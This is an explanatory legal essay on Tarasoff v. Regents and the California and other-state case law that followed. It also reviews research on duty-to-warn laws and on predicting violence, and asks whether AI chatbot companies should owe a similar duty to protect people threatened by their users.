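# Tarasoff v. Regents (1976) and the Duty to Warn for AI Chatbots and Their Makers

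## What did the court decide in Tarasoff, and why?

In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens another person must use reasonable care to protect that person. Lawyers and scholars now argue over whether a similar duty should apply to the makers of AI chatbots. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) starts with a disclosure by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that it suspended a user's account in June 2025 over concerning behaviour and did not notify the authorities. Fortune (2026) applied the ruling's logic to AI companies with special knowledge of a serious threat. OpenAI's founder has likened chatbot conversations to confidential talks with a therapist. Ryan Calo, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026), replied that such confidentiality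 does not necessarily hold when harm is pending.

### Negligence and the duty to act

Negligence is the civil wrong of causing harm by failing to take reasonable care when the law requires it. This requirement is called the duty of care, and without it even very careless conduct is not negligence. The duty is usually easy to find, since people who drive or build, for example, must take care not to injure anyone they foreseeably endanger.

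The common law, the rules judges have built up case by case, distinguishes misfeasance (making a danger worse by one's own conduct) from nonfeasance (failing to act on a danger that someone else created). Courts have been reluctant to impose liability for nonfeasance. For example, a passer-by who watches a stranger drown usually has no legal duty to help. The main exception is a special relationship, which can oblige one person to control another's conduct or to protect a third person from it. The central question in *Tarasoff* was whether a therapist has such a relationship with an outpatient, who comes and goes as he likes.

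### The facts as alleged

Prosenjit Poddar, a student from Bengal at the University of California, Berkeley, met Tatiana Tarasoff at folk dancing classes in the autumn of 1968. He took a New Year's Eve kiss as the start of a serious relationship, but Tarasoff told him that she was not interested. He became depressed and spoke to a friend about killing her. In the summer of 1969, while she was in Brazil, he became a voluntary outpatient at the university's Cowell Memorial Hospital. On 18 August, in his ninth session, he told the psychologist Lawrence Moore that he was going to kill a girl when she came home from Brazil. He did not name her, but Moore could easily have worked out who she was. Buckner and Firestone (2000) reconstructed these events from the court records in *Where the Public Peril Begins*.

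Two days later Moore spoke to two campus police officers and wrote to their chief. In the letter, Moore diagnosed Poddar with an acute and severe "paranoid schizophrenic reaction" and asked the police to take him to a hospital, where Moore would sign an order for 72 hours of emergency detention. Moore also told the police that Poddar could at times seem quite rational. Two psychiatrists at the hospital agreed that Poddar needed confinement. The officers picked him up, found him rational, and let him go after he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Harvey Powelson, the hospital's director of psychiatry, then asked for the letter back, ordered all copies and Moore's therapy notes destroyed, and told his staff to take no further action to detain Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded her brother to share an apartment with him near her home. On 27 October 1969, Poddar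 went to her home and killed her.

A jury convicted Poddar of second-degree murder. The California Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1974 because the trial judge had not properly instructed the jury on diminished capacity. Rather than retry him, the state released him on condition that he leave for India and not return.

Tarasoff's parents sued the therapists, the campus police and the Regents, the university's governing board. The defendants answered with a demurrer, a request to end a lawsuit early because the alleged facts, even if true, give no legal claim. The trial court granted it and an appeals court agreed. On these facts, the high court therefore had to decide only whether the law could give the parents a claim if they were all true. *Tarasoff Redux* (2009), in Psychiatric Times, stresses that there had been no trial, evidentiary hearing or evidence, so details repeated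 in later articles may be right or may be legend. After the ruling the case went back for trial, but the parties settled out of court, according to the 1985 Los Angeles Times article *Doctor-Patient Secrecy Has Its Limits*. No court ever found that Moore, Powelson or anyone else had been negligent.

### The opinion of 1974 and its replacement

The court decided the case twice. Its first opinion, issued on 23 December 1974, is on FindLaw as *Tarasoff v. The Regents of the University of California*. Justice Mathew Tobriner, writing for a majority of five, held that a doctor or psychotherapist who determines, or should determine, that a warning is essential to avert danger from a patient must give that warning. He based this duty first on the relationship between therapist and patient, and second on what he called the "bungled attempt" to confine Poddar, who had broken off therapy after his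 encounter with the police. Continued treatment might have led Poddar to abandon his plan, so the defendants had arguably contributed to the danger and therefore owed a warning. This second ground, an argument from misfeasance, exposed the police to liability along with the therapists.

Therapists objected to an unprecedented requirement to break confidences, and police feared far-reaching liability for releasing people who might turn violent. *No Duty to Warn in California* (Weinstock, Bonnici and colleagues, 2014) attributes the court's decision to rehear the case to these concerns. That is probably right, but it is an inference, because the second opinion neither mentions the first nor gives a reason for the rehearing, as Buckner and Firestone observe. Tobriner also wrote the new opinion, issued on 1 July 1976. It dropped the "bungled attempt" ground and released the police from all liability.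 It also replaced the duty to warn the threatened person, or someone who could be expected to tell her, with a duty to protect her. Depending on the case, the duty to protect may require such a warning, a call to the police or other steps.

Commentators disagree about whether that last change had any effect. Herbert and Young (2002), in *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five*, call the new phrase rhetorical and misleading. Herbert was a law clerk at the court when it decided the case. The two argue that the therapists had already tried everything except warning the victim, so whatever the court wrote about other steps was comment and not binding law. Weinstock and colleagues argue instead that after 1976 a warning was only one of several ways to satisfy the duty. The wording of the 1976 opinion supports them. But Herbert and Young are right about the facts, because failure to warn was the only omission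 for which the parents could still sue.

### Tobriner's reasoning

The California Supreme Court, in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), began from the premise that a legal duty is a conclusion of policy, a judgment that people in a certain position ought to pay for a certain kind of harm. California's starting point is that everyone answers for injuries caused by a want of ordinary care. Under *Rowland v. Christian*, a 1968 decision of the same court, judges depart from that principle only after weighing a set of factors:

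- how foreseeable the harm to the plaintiff was, and how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered injury;
- how closely the defendant's conduct is connected with the injury, and how much moral blame attaches to it;
- the policy of preventing future harm;
- the burden on the defendant, and the consequences for the community, of imposing a duty;
- the availability, cost and prevalence of insurance for the risk.

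Tobriner called foreseeability the most important of these factors. He did not go through them one by one, and Justice William Clark had already complained in his separate 1974 opinion (also on FindLaw) that the majority acknowledged the factors without applying them. Tobriner did some weighing later in the opinion, when he answered the psychiatrists.

Foreseeable harm was not enough to establish a duty, because preventing it meant controlling another person, Poddar. Under the general rule, nobody has a duty to control another person's conduct or to warn those it endangers. Tobriner traced the rule to the law's reluctance to impose liability for failing to act, and called the rule "morally questionable". He wrote that it survives because no one has found a workable standard for cases in which fifty bystanders might all fail to rescue someone. Courts had kept the rule but expanded the list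 of special relationships that justify an exception to it.

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a widely used summary of American injury law, recognises a duty where the defendant has a special relationship with either the dangerous person or the potential victim. The therapists had such a relationship with Poddar, though not with Tarasoff. Earlier California cases had involved both relationships, as when the state placed a violent youth with a foster mother and did not tell her about his history. The California Supreme Court saw no logical reason to require both. It pointed to decisions elsewhere that held doctors liable to people who caught a contagious disease from a patient, when the doctor had failed to diagnose the disease or warn the family. The nearest precedent was a federal case from North Dakota. The Veterans Administration had sent a mental patient to work on a farm without telling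 the farmer about the patient's background, and the patient borrowed a car, drove to his wife's home and killed her.

Psychiatric Times published the complaint that this reasoning is circular, because the law requires a special relationship and the court simply announces that therapist and patient have one. The criticism is only partly fair, since the disease cases are real analogies. But they leave a gap, because a therapist who sees someone for an hour a week can't confine that person as a hospital can. Tobriner repeatedly quoted a 1974 law review article on the dispute by John Fleming and Bruce Maximov, who conceded that the precedents on dangerous patients had so far involved people who were actually detained. According to Buckner and Firestone, the two thought that weaker control over an outpatient should affect which precautions are reasonable but should not cancel the duty.

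Because the therapists had a special relationship with their patient, Tobriner declined in the 1976 opinion to decide whether foreseeability alone could create a duty to protect someone from a third person.

The duty begins when a therapist concludes that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else, or when, by the profession's own standards, he "should determine" as much. A therapist can therefore breach the duty by missing a danger that a reasonably competent colleague would have recognized from the same information. Depending on the case, the therapist may have to warn the intended victim or people likely to tell the victim, call the police, or do whatever else is reasonably necessary. The California Supreme Court declined to require that the therapist know the victim's name. A therapist need not always interrogate a patient or investigate to find out who is in danger,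 but sometimes "a moment's reflection" will reveal it.

The parents could not sue over the failure to confine Poddar. The university's therapists were public employees, and a California statute gives public employees immunity for decisions about whether to confine a person for mental illness. No such immunity covered the failure to warn. The parents conceded that the therapists had notified the police, but the court let them argue that this was not enough once the therapists knew that Poddar was at large.

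### Unreliable predictions and broken confidences

The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies told the California Supreme Court that therapists cannot reliably predict violence, that they tend to overpredict it, and that they are wrong more often than right. Tobriner accepted that prediction is difficult, but replied that the court required only the skill and care that members of the profession ordinarily exercise. A therapist would not be negligent merely because a judgment later proved wrong. In any case, the complaint alleged that these therapists had correctly predicted the killing.

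He also had to deal with *People v. Burnick*, a 1975 decision in which his own court had found psychiatric predictions so uncertain that the state must prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt before committing someone as a mentally disordered sex offender. Tobriner distinguished that case because a wrong commitment takes away a person's liberty, whereas he called the harm from a wrong warning uncertain and conjectural. He considered unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that warnings might save. His answer to the psychiatrists depends on this step, which works only if unnecessary warnings do little harm.

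The therapists also objected that patients will not speak openly unless they trust the therapist to keep silent. Tobriner answered that California's legislature had already weighed this concern. The Evidence Code protects what a patient tells a psychotherapist, except where the patient is dangerous and disclosure is necessary to prevent the danger. That exception permits disclosure but does not require it, so the California Supreme Court used it only to show that confidentiality was not absolute. Tobriner also dismissed the prediction that patients would stay away as speculative, noting that psychiatrists had predicted similar damage from a 1970 ruling and that none had appeared. He wrote that therapists should not routinely reveal threats, which patients rarely carry out, and that when they must disclose, they should do it discreetly and preserve as much privacy as the danger allows. He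 summarized his position with "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," which became the best-known line of the case.

### Why the police owed nothing

The campus police had Moore's letter and had talked to Poddar and briefly held him. The California Supreme Court still ruled that they had no duty to warn Tarasoff, because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar. A separate statute protected them from liability for letting him go. Tobriner also considered whether the officers might owe a duty because their own acts had created the risk, which was roughly the court's theory in 1974, but he found no facts in the record to support it.

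The therapists and the police had much the same information about the same man, but the court found that only the therapists owed Tarasoff a duty. Anyone who reads *Tarasoff* as a rule about knowledge has to explain that difference.

### Mosk and Clark

Three other justices joined Tobriner. Stanley Mosk agreed with the result but rejected the part of the rule covering therapists who "should determine" that a patient is dangerous. He had joined the majority in 1974, but he had since written *Burnick*, and he thought its findings ruled out that part. If psychiatrists cannot predict violence reliably, he reasoned, there is no professional standard for judging a failure to predict it. Mosk would have imposed a duty to warn only where the therapist actually predicted violence. Anything wider, he wrote in his separate opinion, led "from the world of reality into the wonderland of clairvoyance".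 He also doubted that therapists who had already told the police should have to do more, but he left that question for trial.

Clark, joined by Justice Marshall McComb, would have dismissed the suit. In 1974 he had been willing to let it proceed on the narrow ground that the therapists' conduct had increased the risk, but the new majority had abandoned that ground. He argued first that the Lanterman-Petris-Short Act, California's law on mental health commitment, made treatment records confidential and that its listed exceptions did not include warning a threatened private citizen. Therapists would therefore have to break either the statute or the court's new rule. The majority answered that the pleadings did not show that Poddar's therapy fell under the Act.

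Clark's second argument was that the duty would cause more violence than it prevented. He wrote that confidentiality brings people into treatment, gets them to speak fully, and sustains the trust that treatment depends on. Very many patients voice threats, he argued, but very few act on them. Therapists who are liable for wrong predictions will warn or commit patients when in doubt, which will harm patients who make threats as a group, including people whom treatment would have kept from violence. To show how poorly psychiatrists predict violence, he cited a study of 989 patients who had been judged too dangerous for ordinary mental hospitals. After a court decision forced their transfer to such hospitals, only seven did anything serious enough within a year to be sent back.

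The figure is weaker evidence than Clark thought. More than half of those patients had stayed in the hospital voluntarily, so the study does not show what they would have done if released. It also does not test his central claim, that warnings drive patients away and that violence follows. He based that claim on writings by psychiatrists and lawyers and on a survey in which five of every seven people said they would be less open with a psychiatrist who could not promise confidentiality. Tobriner had no better data for his view that the harm was speculative. The two men made opposite predictions about how therapists and patients would behave under a rule that no state had yet tried for long.

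## How did the rule change, and did it save lives?

### The identifiable victim

In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the California Supreme Court considered whether there is a duty to warn when a dangerous person threatens nobody in particular. According to the complaint, the county was holding a juvenile offender, James F., who had said that if released he would kill a young child in his neighbourhood. The county sent him home to his mother on temporary leave without telling her, the police or the neighbours about the threat. Within 24 hours he murdered a boy who lived a few doors away. Justice Richardson, writing for a majority of five, held that the county had no duty to warn anyone. An agency that releases an offender may be liable only if the threat is to a named or "readily identifiable" victim, or to a group of such victims whom it can effectively warn.

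Richardson's reasons were mostly practical. California had about 315,000 people on probation in 1977, and if agencies sent out a warning for every violent offender who had made a general threat, people would stop paying attention. The police would have no duty to act on such a warning, and a mother would be unlikely to tell her neighbours that her son was dangerous. He also quoted a calculation from a law review. Suppose that one person in a thousand will kill, and that a test identifies killers with 95% accuracy. Among 100,000 people, the test flags 95 of the 100 killers but also 4,995 people who would not kill, so fewer than 2% of those flagged are killers.

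Tobriner, who had written *Tarasoff*, dissented, but the majority's limit became the law. He argued that whether a victim is identifiable affects which precaution is reasonable, not whether there is a duty. A doctor must warn a patient whose medicine makes driving dangerous, even though nobody knows in advance which motorists the warning will protect. In this case the county could have told the mother, who might then have kept her son away from small children. Tobriner has the better argument on that point, because the objections to mass warnings do not apply to a conversation with one parent.

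In 1983 a federal appeals court applying California law found that the victim was identifiable even though the patient had made no specific threat. Phillip Jablonski agreed to a psychiatric examination at a Veterans Administration hospital after apparently trying to rape the mother of Melinda Kimball, the woman he lived with. The police phoned the hospital with his criminal record, but the doctor who took the call did not pass it on. Jablonski told the examining psychiatrist that he had been treated before but would not say where. Nobody looked for the records, which showed that he had repeatedly tried to kill his wife. Kimball twice told doctors she was afraid of him, and they suggested she stay away. He killed her two days after his second appointment.

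Judge Wallace, in *Jablonski v. United States of America* (1983), upheld three findings of malpractice, each enough for liability: the hospital had failed to record and pass on what the police said, to obtain Jablonski's old records, and to warn Kimball adequately. None was a failure to commit Jablonski. The court considered Kimball a foreseeable victim because Jablonski's history pointed to violence against women close to him, so the doctors were responsible for what they would have learned from records they never requested.

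### California's statute

Another 1983 decision, *Hedlund v. Superior Court*, extended the duty to people close to the intended victim, in that case a child sitting beside his mother when a patient shot her. The legislature responded in 1985 with section 43.92 of the Civil Code. According to a committee analysis that Justice Boland quotes in *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004), the bill would abolish liability for "the mere failure to predict and warn of potential violence".

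Under the current text of California Civil Code § 43.92 (2026), a psychotherapist is not liable for failing to predict a patient's violence or to protect anyone from it unless the patient has communicated to the therapist "a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim or victims". A therapist who then makes reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and a law enforcement agency has met the duty and is not liable. The rule is close to what Mosk wanted in 1976, since therapists are no longer liable for dangers that they merely should have foreseen. Jablonski's doctors would probably have a good defence today to the claim that they failed to warn Kimball.

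The statute refers to a threat that "the patient" communicates, and in *Ewing* the courts had to decide how literally to take those words. Geno Colello, a former Los Angeles police officer, was in treatment with David Goldstein, a marriage and family therapist. In June 2001 Colello told his father that he was thinking of harming Keith Ewing, his former girlfriend's new boyfriend. The father told Goldstein, who arranged for Colello to enter a hospital that evening. The hospital psychiatrist discharged Colello the next day, although Goldstein urged against it. A day later Colello killed Ewing and then himself. Ewing's parents sued, and the trial court ended the case before trial because the threat had not come from the patient himself.

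Boland reversed that ruling, holding that a threat an immediate family member shares to further the patient's treatment counts as a communication from the patient. He did not find Goldstein liable, and he thought it plausible that Goldstein had believed Colello was a danger only to himself. In the parents' related case against the hospital, *Ewing v. Northridge Hosp. Med Center* (2004), the California Court of Appeal held that the central question is whether the therapist actually believed the patient posed a serious risk of grave injury to an identifiable person, and that a jury can decide this without expert witnesses.

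The *Ewing* rulings left open whether a therapist who hospitalizes a patient, as Goldstein did, must also give a warning. Weinstock, Vari and colleagues (2006), in *Back to the Past in California*, argued that the drafters had intended warning to be only one way to discharge the duty. The California Legislature (2006) amended the section that year and made clear, by implication, that a therapist may also satisfy the duty by other reasonable steps, as the California Board of Psychology's *SB 1134 (Yee)* (2012) explains. A further amendment, in force since 1 January 2013, renamed the "duty to warn and protect" a "duty to protect" and declared that the change was not substantive. A therapist who chooses some other step can therefore still win, but has to show that the step was reasonable, because the immunity covers only therapists who tell both the victim and the police.

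A separate statute limits therapists' choice about involving the police. When a patient makes a serious threat of violence, a licensed psychotherapist must report the patient to local law enforcement within 24 hours, according to *Your Duty to Report Serious Threats of Violence*, by CAMFT, an association of California family therapists.

### Suicide, and helpers who are not therapists

California courts have refused to extend *Tarasoff* to patients who threaten only themselves. Tammy Bellah died of an overdose in 1973 while under the care of a Berkeley psychiatrist, Daniel Greenson, who had written in his notes that she was disposed to suicide. Her parents sued because he had not told them. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), the California Court of Appeal held that he had no duty to do so. *Tarasoff* allows a therapist to break a confidence to avert danger to others, and the judges thought that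 forced disclosure of suicidal feelings could well inhibit treatment. The California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists adds that disclosure can rupture the patient's relationship with the therapist and so increase the risk of suicide.

The psychiatrist still owed a duty to his patient. The Court of Appeal said the parents had alleged enough for an ordinary malpractice claim, since a psychiatrist who knows that a patient is likely to attempt suicide must take the precautions that good practice requires. The parents lost, however, because they had sued too late.

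The parents of Kenneth Nally asked the courts to go further. Nally, 24, belonged to a large Protestant church in Los Angeles County and received counselling from its pastors. In March 1979 he took an overdose, and in hospital he told two of the pastors that he was sorry he had not succeeded. They told nobody, and he shot himself about three weeks after the overdose. An appeals court held that "nontherapist counselors", people who counsel others about emotional or spiritual problems without a psychotherapist's licence, must refer suicidal people to professionals. Chief Justice Lucas rejected that duty in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988).

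In 1976, Tobriner left open whether foreseeability alone could create a duty. Lucas answered that neither foreseeable harm nor knowledge of the danger is enough to create a special relationship. Earlier cases had imposed a duty to prevent suicide only where a hospital or its doctors had charge of the patient, and the pastors had no control over Nally's surroundings. The connection between their conduct and his death was also weak. Five physicians and a psychiatrist had examined him after the overdose, and his parents had refused to have him committed. Lucas feared that liability would discourage voluntary and religious counselling, and that people in need would stay away if their disclosures could lead to commitment. He wrote about relationships that were "voluntary, noncommercial and noncustodial", so the ruling does not settle what a paid service would owe.

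### Relationship first, policy second

The Regents were defendants again in a case over a 2009 stabbing at UCLA. Damon Thompson, a student who heard voices, had complained for months that other students were insulting him. University staff discussed him at weekly meetings, and a teaching assistant later testified that Thompson had often named Katherine Rosen as one of the students he was complaining about. Thompson stabbed Rosen during a chemistry class, and she survived. In *The Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (2018), the California Supreme Court held that a university has a special relationship with its students and must take reasonable care to protect them from foreseeable violence during curricular activities. The court did not decide whether UCLA had been negligent.

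According to the opinion, one party in a special relationship depends on the other for protection, and the other has superior control over the means of providing it. The relationship has boundaries, so the duty is owed to a limited group rather than the public at large. Often the party that owes the duty also benefits from the relationship, as a shop benefits from its customers. Rosen's claim rested on UCLA's relationship with her, the victim. A duty to control a dangerous person instead requires a relationship with that person which brings an ability to control his conduct. The court left open whether UCLA had a duty to control Thompson.

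Three years later, in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the same court settled how judges should combine the special relationship with the policy factors from *Rowland v. Christian*. The case concerned a coach's sexual abuse of teenage taekwondo athletes. Under Justice Kruger's opinion, a court first asks whether there is a special relationship "or some other set of circumstances giving rise to an affirmative duty to protect". If there is, the court then asks whether the *Rowland* factors are a reason to limit that duty. The law firm Severson & Werson's summary notes that those factors cannot create a duty if the court finds none at the first step. According to Horvitz & Levy, which represented USA Taekwondo, the appeals court had used this analysis to clear the US Olympic Committee while leaving USA Taekwondo open to liability. A plaintiff in California therefore can't succeed just by showing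 that the harm was foreseeable and the precaution cheap.

### Fifty states

In April 2026, Lior counted 29 states with a mandatory duty to warn or protect, 17 that permit therapists to disclose a threat but don't require it, and four with neither rule. In ten of the states that recognize the duty, it comes from court decisions, not a statute. These counts depend on judgment because many of the laws are hard to classify. California's statute, for example, is written as a grant of immunity.

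States also disagree about whom the duty protects. Washington has one of the broadest rules. In *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016), its Supreme Court heard a case in which a psychiatric outpatient had killed his former fiancée and one of her sons, and then himself. Over years of treatment he had spoken of suicidal and homicidal thoughts, but had never named the family as targets. The court held that a mental health professional must act with reasonable care, by the standards of the profession, to protect a patient's foreseeable victims, even if the patient has not identified them. Tobriner took roughly this position in his *Thompson* dissent. In California the same claim would probably fail under section 43.92, because the patient had not communicated a threat against an identifiable person.

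### Homicides, therapists and predictions

States adopted these laws in different years and forms, so researchers can compare the outcomes. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards did this with a fixed-effects model, which follows each state over time and controls for its permanent characteristics and for changes common to all states in a given year. He estimated that mandatory duty-to-warn laws raised homicides by about 5%. In a 2013 paper, he had estimated a rise of 8 to 10% in adolescent suicides. His proposed explanations for the homicides, which are close to Clark's, are that patients conceal violent thoughts and that therapists avoid the subject or turn risky patients away.

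The estimate covers all homicides, so it already subtracts any lives that warnings saved. If it is right, the laws led to more deaths than they prevented. But there are good reasons to doubt it. States did not adopt the laws at random, and homicide rose and fell at different times in different states over the decades when they did. A fixed-effects model cannot separate the effect of a new law from that of a local crime wave that coincided with it. The figures also don't show whether any of the killers had ever seen a therapist. The United States had roughly 20,000 homicides a year in the 1980s, so a 5% rise nationwide would mean about 1,000 more deaths a year, nearly all at the hands of people who were in treatment or would otherwise have been. That is a large effect for a rule that many patients have probably never heard of. The study is therefore only weak evidence that mandatory duties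 cause killings, though it is a reason to doubt that they prevent many.

The evidence on how therapists reacted is a little clearer. Givelber, Bowers and Blitch surveyed psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers in several large cities for *Tarasoff, Myth and Reality* (1984). Most had heard of the case, including many outside California, where it was not binding, and many thought it required a warning when it required only reasonable care. This complicates Edwards's comparison, because therapists in states without a law may have behaved as if they had one, which would hide part of any effect, good or bad. The survey relied on therapists' own accounts and did not check whether the warnings helped the people who received them.

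Clinicians predict violence better than chance, though not by much. Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner's *The Accuracy of Predictions of Violence to Others* (1993) followed 357 psychiatric emergency patients whom clinicians had judged likely to be violent and 357 similar patients who had raised no such concern. Over six months, 53% of the first group and 36% of the second were violent. For women, the predictions were no better than chance. Structured questionnaires and scoring tools also flag many people who do not become violent. Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012) pooled studies of such tools covering 24,827 people and found that 41% of those rated at moderate or high risk went on to be violent, compared with 9% of those rated at low risk.

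These results support using such tools more to rule out danger than to identify who is dangerous. They also make the task that *Tarasoff* set look easier than it is, because most of the violence in these studies was assault, in groups where assault was common. Killing is far rarer, so a therapist trying to identify a future killer faces a problem much closer to the arithmetic in *Thompson*. Section 43.92 eases the problem because the duty arises only after a patient makes a threat, but the therapist still has to judge which threats are serious.

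## Should the duty extend to AI companies?

### The case for a narrow duty

Lior makes the fullest argument for extending the duty. Lior reads *Tarasoff* to mean that someone may have to act if they have special knowledge of a serious danger and a particular responsibility for the person who poses it. AI companies often have such knowledge because people tell chatbots about violent and suicidal thoughts, and most companies run classifiers, software that scores conversations and flags those that may show danger.

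Lior also thinks confidentiality is less of an obstacle than it was in 1976. A therapist who warns a victim breaks a professional obligation, but an AI company owes its users much less confidentiality. Even therapy chatbots fall outside the confidentiality rules that bind licensed professionals, as Stiefel noted in *The Chatbot Will See You Now* (2019). Lior argues that this weak protection, which critics usually deplore, makes a duty to disclose easier to justify.

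*AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (Lior, 2026) proposes a narrow duty that would apply only when a system has flagged a user and humans have reviewed the case, starting with the most serious and credible threats. The company might then restrict the account, alert the authorities, or notify an emergency contact.

Lior's proposal also has the tactical advantage of avoiding the question of whether a chatbot is a product. Many suits against AI companies raise that question because they rely on strict product liability, under which a maker pays for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. Courts have typically treated software as a service, according to Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*. In a negligence case, the court instead considers what the company knew and whether it responded with reasonable care. (This also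 differs from a product failure-to-warn claim, which concerns what a maker told users about its own product's dangers.) But the plaintiff must first establish a duty of care, which under *Brown* requires a special relationship or some comparable circumstance, and whether AI companies meet that requirement is also an open question.

Two other proposals start from the resemblance to therapy. *Should AI Psychotherapy App Marketers Have a Tarasoff Duty?* argues that AI programs that patients use for therapy must warn potential victims, as human therapists must. The law professor Eugene Volokh summarises the article in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty*. Ryan Calo, quoted by Tech Policy Lab, more tentatively wonders whether an obligation to warn would be appropriate "to the extent that someone is substituting chat for a therapist". His test depends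 on how a person uses the chatbot, so it could cover a general assistant that nobody sells as therapy.

### Devices that report on their users

Volokh is sceptical of *Tarasoff* itself, but he finds the therapy-app argument legally plausible, because judges created the duty and could apply it to software. He worries more about how much further the duty could extend. *Tarasoff* is unusual in imposing a duty on someone who did not contribute to the harm. Ordinary tort law already requires reasonable care from people who help someone do something dangerous, for example by lending a car to a reckless driver. A carmaker also supplies the car, so Volokh asks whether it would have to call the police if its sensors could detect drunken steering. He also asks whether Amazon's Alexa would have to report a question that sounds like preparation for a crime. Zenor, in *If You See Something, Say Something*,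 asks the same about home assistants that detect signs of alcoholism, depression or violence.

Volokh suggests that perhaps no such duty should exist, because people may have a right not to have their own possessions watch and report on them. If so, legislatures or courts may have to reject the duty explicitly, since existing legal principles push manufacturers towards surveillance.

Lior's limit answers part of this, because a company that has already read the conversation doesn't need to add new monitoring. But a plaintiff's lawyer would soon argue that a company able to flag some threats should have flagged more. I don't expect the limit to hold without a statute or a firm appellate ruling. Rejecting *Tarasoff* would not remove the pressure, since Volokh's examples mostly rest on older law.

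### Is there a special relationship?

Knowing about a danger does not by itself create a duty. The campus police knew about Poddar but had no duty to warn Tarasoff. The pastors in *Nally* knew that the young man was suicidal, and the court found no duty there either. Under the UCLA ruling, a plaintiff would have to show that users depend on the company and that the company has some control over their conduct.

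Therapy apps come closest to meeting this test. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* reports that psychiatrists and psychologists supervised the design of one such app, Wysa, and that these apps direct users who report suicidal distress to crisis services. The companies' main defence is in their terms of use. *Ethical Issues for Direct-to-Consumer Digital Psychotherapy Apps* describes services that present themselves as a reasonable alternative to therapy but deny in their terms that they provide it. Such a disclaimer should carry little weight in a *Tarasoff* claim, because the threatened person never agreed to the terms.

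Users may become more attached to companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, than to a therapist they see weekly, and the chatbots' makers profit from that attachment. This is evidence that users depend on the chatbots. But users don't consult a companion for trained judgment, so there is no professional standard like the one Tobriner relied on.

A general assistant is the hardest case because the same person may ask it for a recipe and then describe a plan to kill someone. Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Governing Mental Health AI* argues that purpose-built and general chatbots may create different expectations and risks, and so need different rules. Calo's test would cover people who use an assistant as a therapist, but the company could identify them only by examining their conversations.

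An AI company has little control over any user. It can close an account, change the chatbot's answers or call the police, but it can't detain anyone. Poddar's therapists had little control over him either, but they were treating him and could start the process of having him committed.

The reason conversations with AI lack a therapist's privilege complicates Lior's point about confidentiality. Harvard JOLT Digest explains that AI systems have no licence, take no oath and face no professional sanction. These facts also make an AI company look less like a therapist. Weak confidentiality therefore removes an objection to the duty but is not itself a reason to impose it.

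### What courts have said about websites

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law, shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a woman alleged that two men had used a modelling website to lure her to a fake audition, where they raped her, and that the site's owner already knew about the men but warned nobody. The federal appeals court for the western states let her claim proceed. Section 230 bars claims that treat a site as the publisher of someone else's words, but the owner could have given a warning without removing or changing any posts.

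That ruling helped plaintiffs less than they hoped. Fenwick's *9th Circ Limits CDA Immunity From Failure to Warn Cases* noted that the judges had not found a special relationship, and that courts generally hold that a paid subscription alone does not create one. The same appeals court revived a suit against the dating site Match.com but later dismissed it because the plaintiff had no special relationship with the site (Eric Goldman's blog, *Failure-to-Warn Claim Against Match.com Fails*, 2018).

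In *Dyroff v. The Ultimate Software Group* (2019), the Ninth Circuit ruled for the operator of an anonymous social network. Wesley Greer had asked on the site where he could buy heroin. The site emailed him when a dealer posted in the same group, and the heroin he bought contained fentanyl, which killed him. His mother alleged that the operator knew or should have known that users were selling drugs. The court held that Section 230 protected the site's recommendations and notifications because they were neutral tools for passing on other people's content. It also found that the operator had no duty to warn Greer, since those tools worked the same way for every group and had not made his position worse.

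These cases are only partly relevant to chatbots. The plaintiffs had used the sites, or were suing for someone who had, and claimed the sites should have warned about other users. A *Tarasoff* plaintiff would usually be an outsider whose claim is based on the company's relationship with the attacker. The websites also carried messages between strangers, whereas a chatbot writes half of the conversation. Section 230 may be a weak defence to a claim that a company should have called the police about a private chat, because such a call would not require the company to remove or change anything. However, the owner in *Internet Brands* had allegedly learned about the rapists from an outside source, so a duty to scan users' messages would involve much more monitoring than the warning at issue there.

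### Who knows about the threat?

A therapist hears and understands a patient's threat, but a chatbot can respond to a threat, and a classifier can score it, without any employee seeing it. California's rulings on therapists make actual belief in the danger central, and courts normally attribute to a company what its employees know. The safest point to start the duty is therefore when a person reviews the threat, as Lior proposes.

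The objection is that a company could then ignore what its own systems flag. One reply is that a company that left a long series of serious flags unread would be in much the same position as the doctors in *Jablonski*, who never requested their patient's old records. Lior makes roughly this argument about the lawsuit over Jonathan Gavalas's suicide, which alleges that Google's systems flagged his account 38 times. The argument is much weaker if the company ignored a single low score among millions.

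Reviewers may also be poor judges of danger. Lior concedes that they are not clinicians, and even clinicians judge danger only somewhat better than chance. Mosk's complaint is stronger here because chat reviewers have no established profession whose ordinary skill could set the standard. *Your robot therapist is not your therapist* suggests that a chatbot could alert a human therapist, who would decide whether to break confidentiality. That could work for an app attached to a clinic, although the therapists might have to be on call at all hours.

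### Unnamed victims and suicidal users

Many violent conversations name no target. Under *Thompson*, a general threat creates no duty to warn, but a threat against a particular school might, because someone could warn the school. In *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) would normally allow a police report only for an imminent danger to an identifiable person, place or group. They make an exception when a conversation reveals concrete preparations, such as obtaining a weapon, and a human reviewer confirms both intent and a realistic possibility of an attack. The exception is sensible because an attacker may buy a gun before choosing a date.

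Federal privacy law may limit whom an AI company can warn. The Stored Communications Act lets providers disclose messages to government authorities in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. Cheon and colleagues leave open whether the Act covers chatbots. If it does, the emergency exception would let a company send a conversation to the police but not to the intended victim. The duty might then amount to calling the police, which Poddar's therapists had already done.

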